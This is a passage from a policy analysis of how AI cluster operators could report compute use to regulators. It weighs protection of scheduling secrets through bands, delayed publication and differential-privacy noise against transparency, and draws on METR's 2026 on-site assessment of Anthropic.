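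Outsiders have also inferred a cloud provider's hidden rules from data it published. Amazon used to let customers bid for spare computing capacity at a "spot" price. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda et al., 2013) analysed the history of those prices, without any records of individual jobs. It concluded that, contrary to what many people assumed, supply and demand usually didn't drive the prices, and that Amazon was probably generating them at random within a narrow range, using a hidden minimum price.

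Neither study reconstructed the scheduler of an AI cluster. Researchers mostly use public traces to test new schedulers, so there is little direct evidence of how much of a scheduling method a determined rival could recover. Some parts of the method would be hard to infer from any log. Job records might show that the scheduler frees chips at 09:30 every day in time for a peak at 10:00, but not which facts about customers it used to forecast that peak. Leaving out server names would also hide most of the placement method.

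Checking only a sample of the log also gives scheduling methods some protection. To infer priorities, an outsider needs to see which jobs competed for chips at the same moment. An auditor who examines 300 chip-hours scattered across the month will seldom see both a large job and the small ones it displaced. Sampling is therefore much safer for the operator than handing over the full log of 50,000 jobs, although an auditor who finds errors may need to see more of it.

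### Coarser, later and wider figures

Longer reporting periods hide the daily cycle, but they are less effective at hiding the date of a long training run, as the two monthly totals above showed.

Wide bands make those dates harder to work out. If the operator reported only that pre-training took between 30% and 40% of its 6.48 million allocated chip-hours, the rival's figure of 20 days would become a range of 16 to 22. A promised pause would still be visible because the share would drop by several bands. But if a share moved into the next band when little else had changed, a reader could guess that it was close to the boundary. A 35% legal cap would also fall in the middle of the 30% to 40% band, so the public couldn't tell whether the operator had complied. Regulators should set the edges of the bands at the legal limits.

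Delayed publication protects information that goes out of date. Once a model is on sale, the start date of its training run is of little use to a competitor. Priority rules can stay the same for years, so a six-month delay would barely protect them. Delay also weakens public scrutiny, since a six-week pause would have ended long before outsiders could check it. The regulator should receive the figures on time even if publication is delayed.

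Under EU data centre law, each site's filing is confidential, but totals for each member state and for the EU are public. This works well when many companies contribute to a total, but AI computing is concentrated in a few. For example, a country might have three operators that use 7.2 million, 3.0 million and 0.3 million chip-hours. If the government publishes the total of 10.5 million, the second operator can subtract its own hours and get 7.5 million, which is within about 4% of the largest operator's figure. National statistics offices often withhold a total when one contributor could estimate another's figure this closely. A regulator of AI clusters would have to do the same or publish a combined total for several countries.

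*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies a similar split to single companies. Each company would keep a detailed log of its workloads, including the owner or customer account, chip type, time window and, for inference, whether the output feeds into training. An outside auditor would check the company's totals. The public would see only coarse shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64% of compute goes to research that improves the models' capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the other 10% is divided among three smaller categories.

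That public disclosure would not expose any priority rule. The two-week interval is more debatable, because a rival could work out when a large run began sooner than with monthly figures. Dean and Larsen want the data to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they have reason to accept that risk. They also want the company to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. This is a good check on misclassification, but it would reveal what some of the company's researchers are working on.

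### Adding noise to a published total

An operator can also add random noise to a figure before publishing it. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), provides a way to calculate how much noise is needed. The noise must be large enough that no result is more than e^ε times as likely with a particular tenant present as without that tenant, or the reverse. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

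At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain company was a tenant could be at most 73% sure after reading the report. A standard way to achieve this is to draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × largest change one tenant could make ÷ ε

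Suppose the operator wants to hide any tenant that uses up to 100 chips for the whole month, or 72,000 chip-hours. For one published total, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 102,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the 7.2 million installed. This would hardly affect a reader who wanted to know how the whole fleet was used, and it is less than the error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen think even a robust audit could leave. The same noise matters more for smaller totals, since it is 8.5% of the 1.20 million chip-hours that went to external customers and 42% of the 0.24 million that went to experiments.

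The noise needed grows quickly with the size of the secret and with the number of figures:

| What the operator hides at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise (chip-hours) | Share of the monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant of 72,000 chip-hours, in one total | 102,000 | 1.4% |
| The same tenant, in a full ledger | 204,000 on each line | 2.8% |
| The same tenant, in 12 monthly totals | 1.22 million on each total | 17% |
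| A training run of 2.40 million chip-hours, in one total | 3.39 million | 47% |

The full ledger needs twice as much noise because the total installed hours are fixed. If the tenant left, its 72,000 hours would move from one line to another, perhaps to unallocated time. Twelve monthly totals need twelve times as much noise because a reader could combine them to look for a customer who was there all year.

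Adding enough noise to hide the training run would make the report worthless, because the noise would typically be larger than the run itself and some published totals would be negative. It would also defeat the purpose of the rule, since large training runs are what many regulators most want to see. Noise can't hide a very large customer either, such as Anthropic, which said it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1.

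Adding noise would make hourly totals useless. To hide the 100-chip tenant across all 720 hours of the month, the operator would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 102,000 chip-hours to every hourly figure, about ten times the 10,000 chip-hours that the whole cluster supplies in an hour.

A dishonest operator that chose the random number itself could shift a total by 100,000 chip-hours in its own favour and blame chance. The operator should therefore give the regulator the exact total, and the two should generate the random number together. They should draw it only once for each figure, because anyone who saw several noisy versions of the same total could average them and remove much of the noise.

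### METR's access to Anthropic

Instead of blurring the figures, an operator can let a few outsiders see everything on its premises and publish only their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

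春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team had, and that it had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

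The agreement limited the harm from redactions by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard to describe without giving it away. The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

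Readers still can't test the conclusions for themselves, which makes disputes like the one over Anthropic's acceleration harder to settle. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If effective labour and research compute both doubled, labour alone would multiply progress by 1.46 and compute alone by 1.37, which together make 2. AI's share of the credit therefore depends on how much research compute grew, which a capacity ledger would record. Publishing that growth rate would narrow the disagreement without disclosing how Anthropic schedules jobs.

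A workload audit should need fewer redactions than METR's assessment did, because a ledger mostly contains quantities that an auditor can check, while METR had to interpret evidence that often had several plausible explanations. A reporting rule could let the operator redact descriptions of its scheduler and customers but not the category totals, and have the regulator settle disputes. The auditor should see both the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and can then tell the public whether the redactions change the result.

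Inspection on site is slow and expensive. METR's eleven-week inspection took about 28 weeks of one person's work and covered one question at one company. Inspection also concentrates sensitive knowledge in an organisation that attackers may target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If auditors have to leave job records on the operator's machines and take away only their conclusions, a break-in at the auditor would expose much less.

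### The operator's case and the regulator's

The operator's best argument is that disclosures accumulate. Each monthly total may be harmless, but a competitor can combine two years of them with invoices, satellite images, job advertisements and its own records as a supplier. The operator can't predict what someone will infer from all this, and it can't take a figure back once it is public. Anthropic also cites safety as a reason for its redactions, because information that helps one developer use its chips better could help others build powerful models sooner. A regulator that wants to slow AI development should take that concern seriously.

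Job records and hourly totals can reveal how a scheduler makes decisions, so the argument for protecting them is convincing. It is much less convincing for monthly shares by category, because operators have voluntarily released more detailed data and analysts already estimate the shares from outside. As totals accumulate, they mainly reveal growth, large customers and training dates. Reporting ranges instead of exact figures, delaying publication and filing confidentially can protect most of that information.

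The regulator's best argument is that secrecy about results leaves everyone dependent on someone else's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar argument about AI risk in general. She warns that the science is immature, that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Likewise, if only the operator and one auditor know what counts as research in a workload report, other experts can't notice a poor definition.

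That argument supports publishing definitions, methods of calculation and coarse totals, but it doesn't require publishing the job queue. An outside expert can criticise a rule that counts rollouts as inference without knowing which jobs ran at a given time. The expert can also ask why pre-training hours rose during a promised pause without knowing how the scheduler allocated the chips.

When an operator asks to withhold a figure, the regulator should therefore ask who would use the figure and what they could work out from it. "Amazon could calculate how much we rent from Google" is a specific reason to keep a total confidential, and the regulator can respond by publishing a percentage instead. "Our scheduler is proprietary" is a good reason to withhold the job log, but not the share of chips used to train models.
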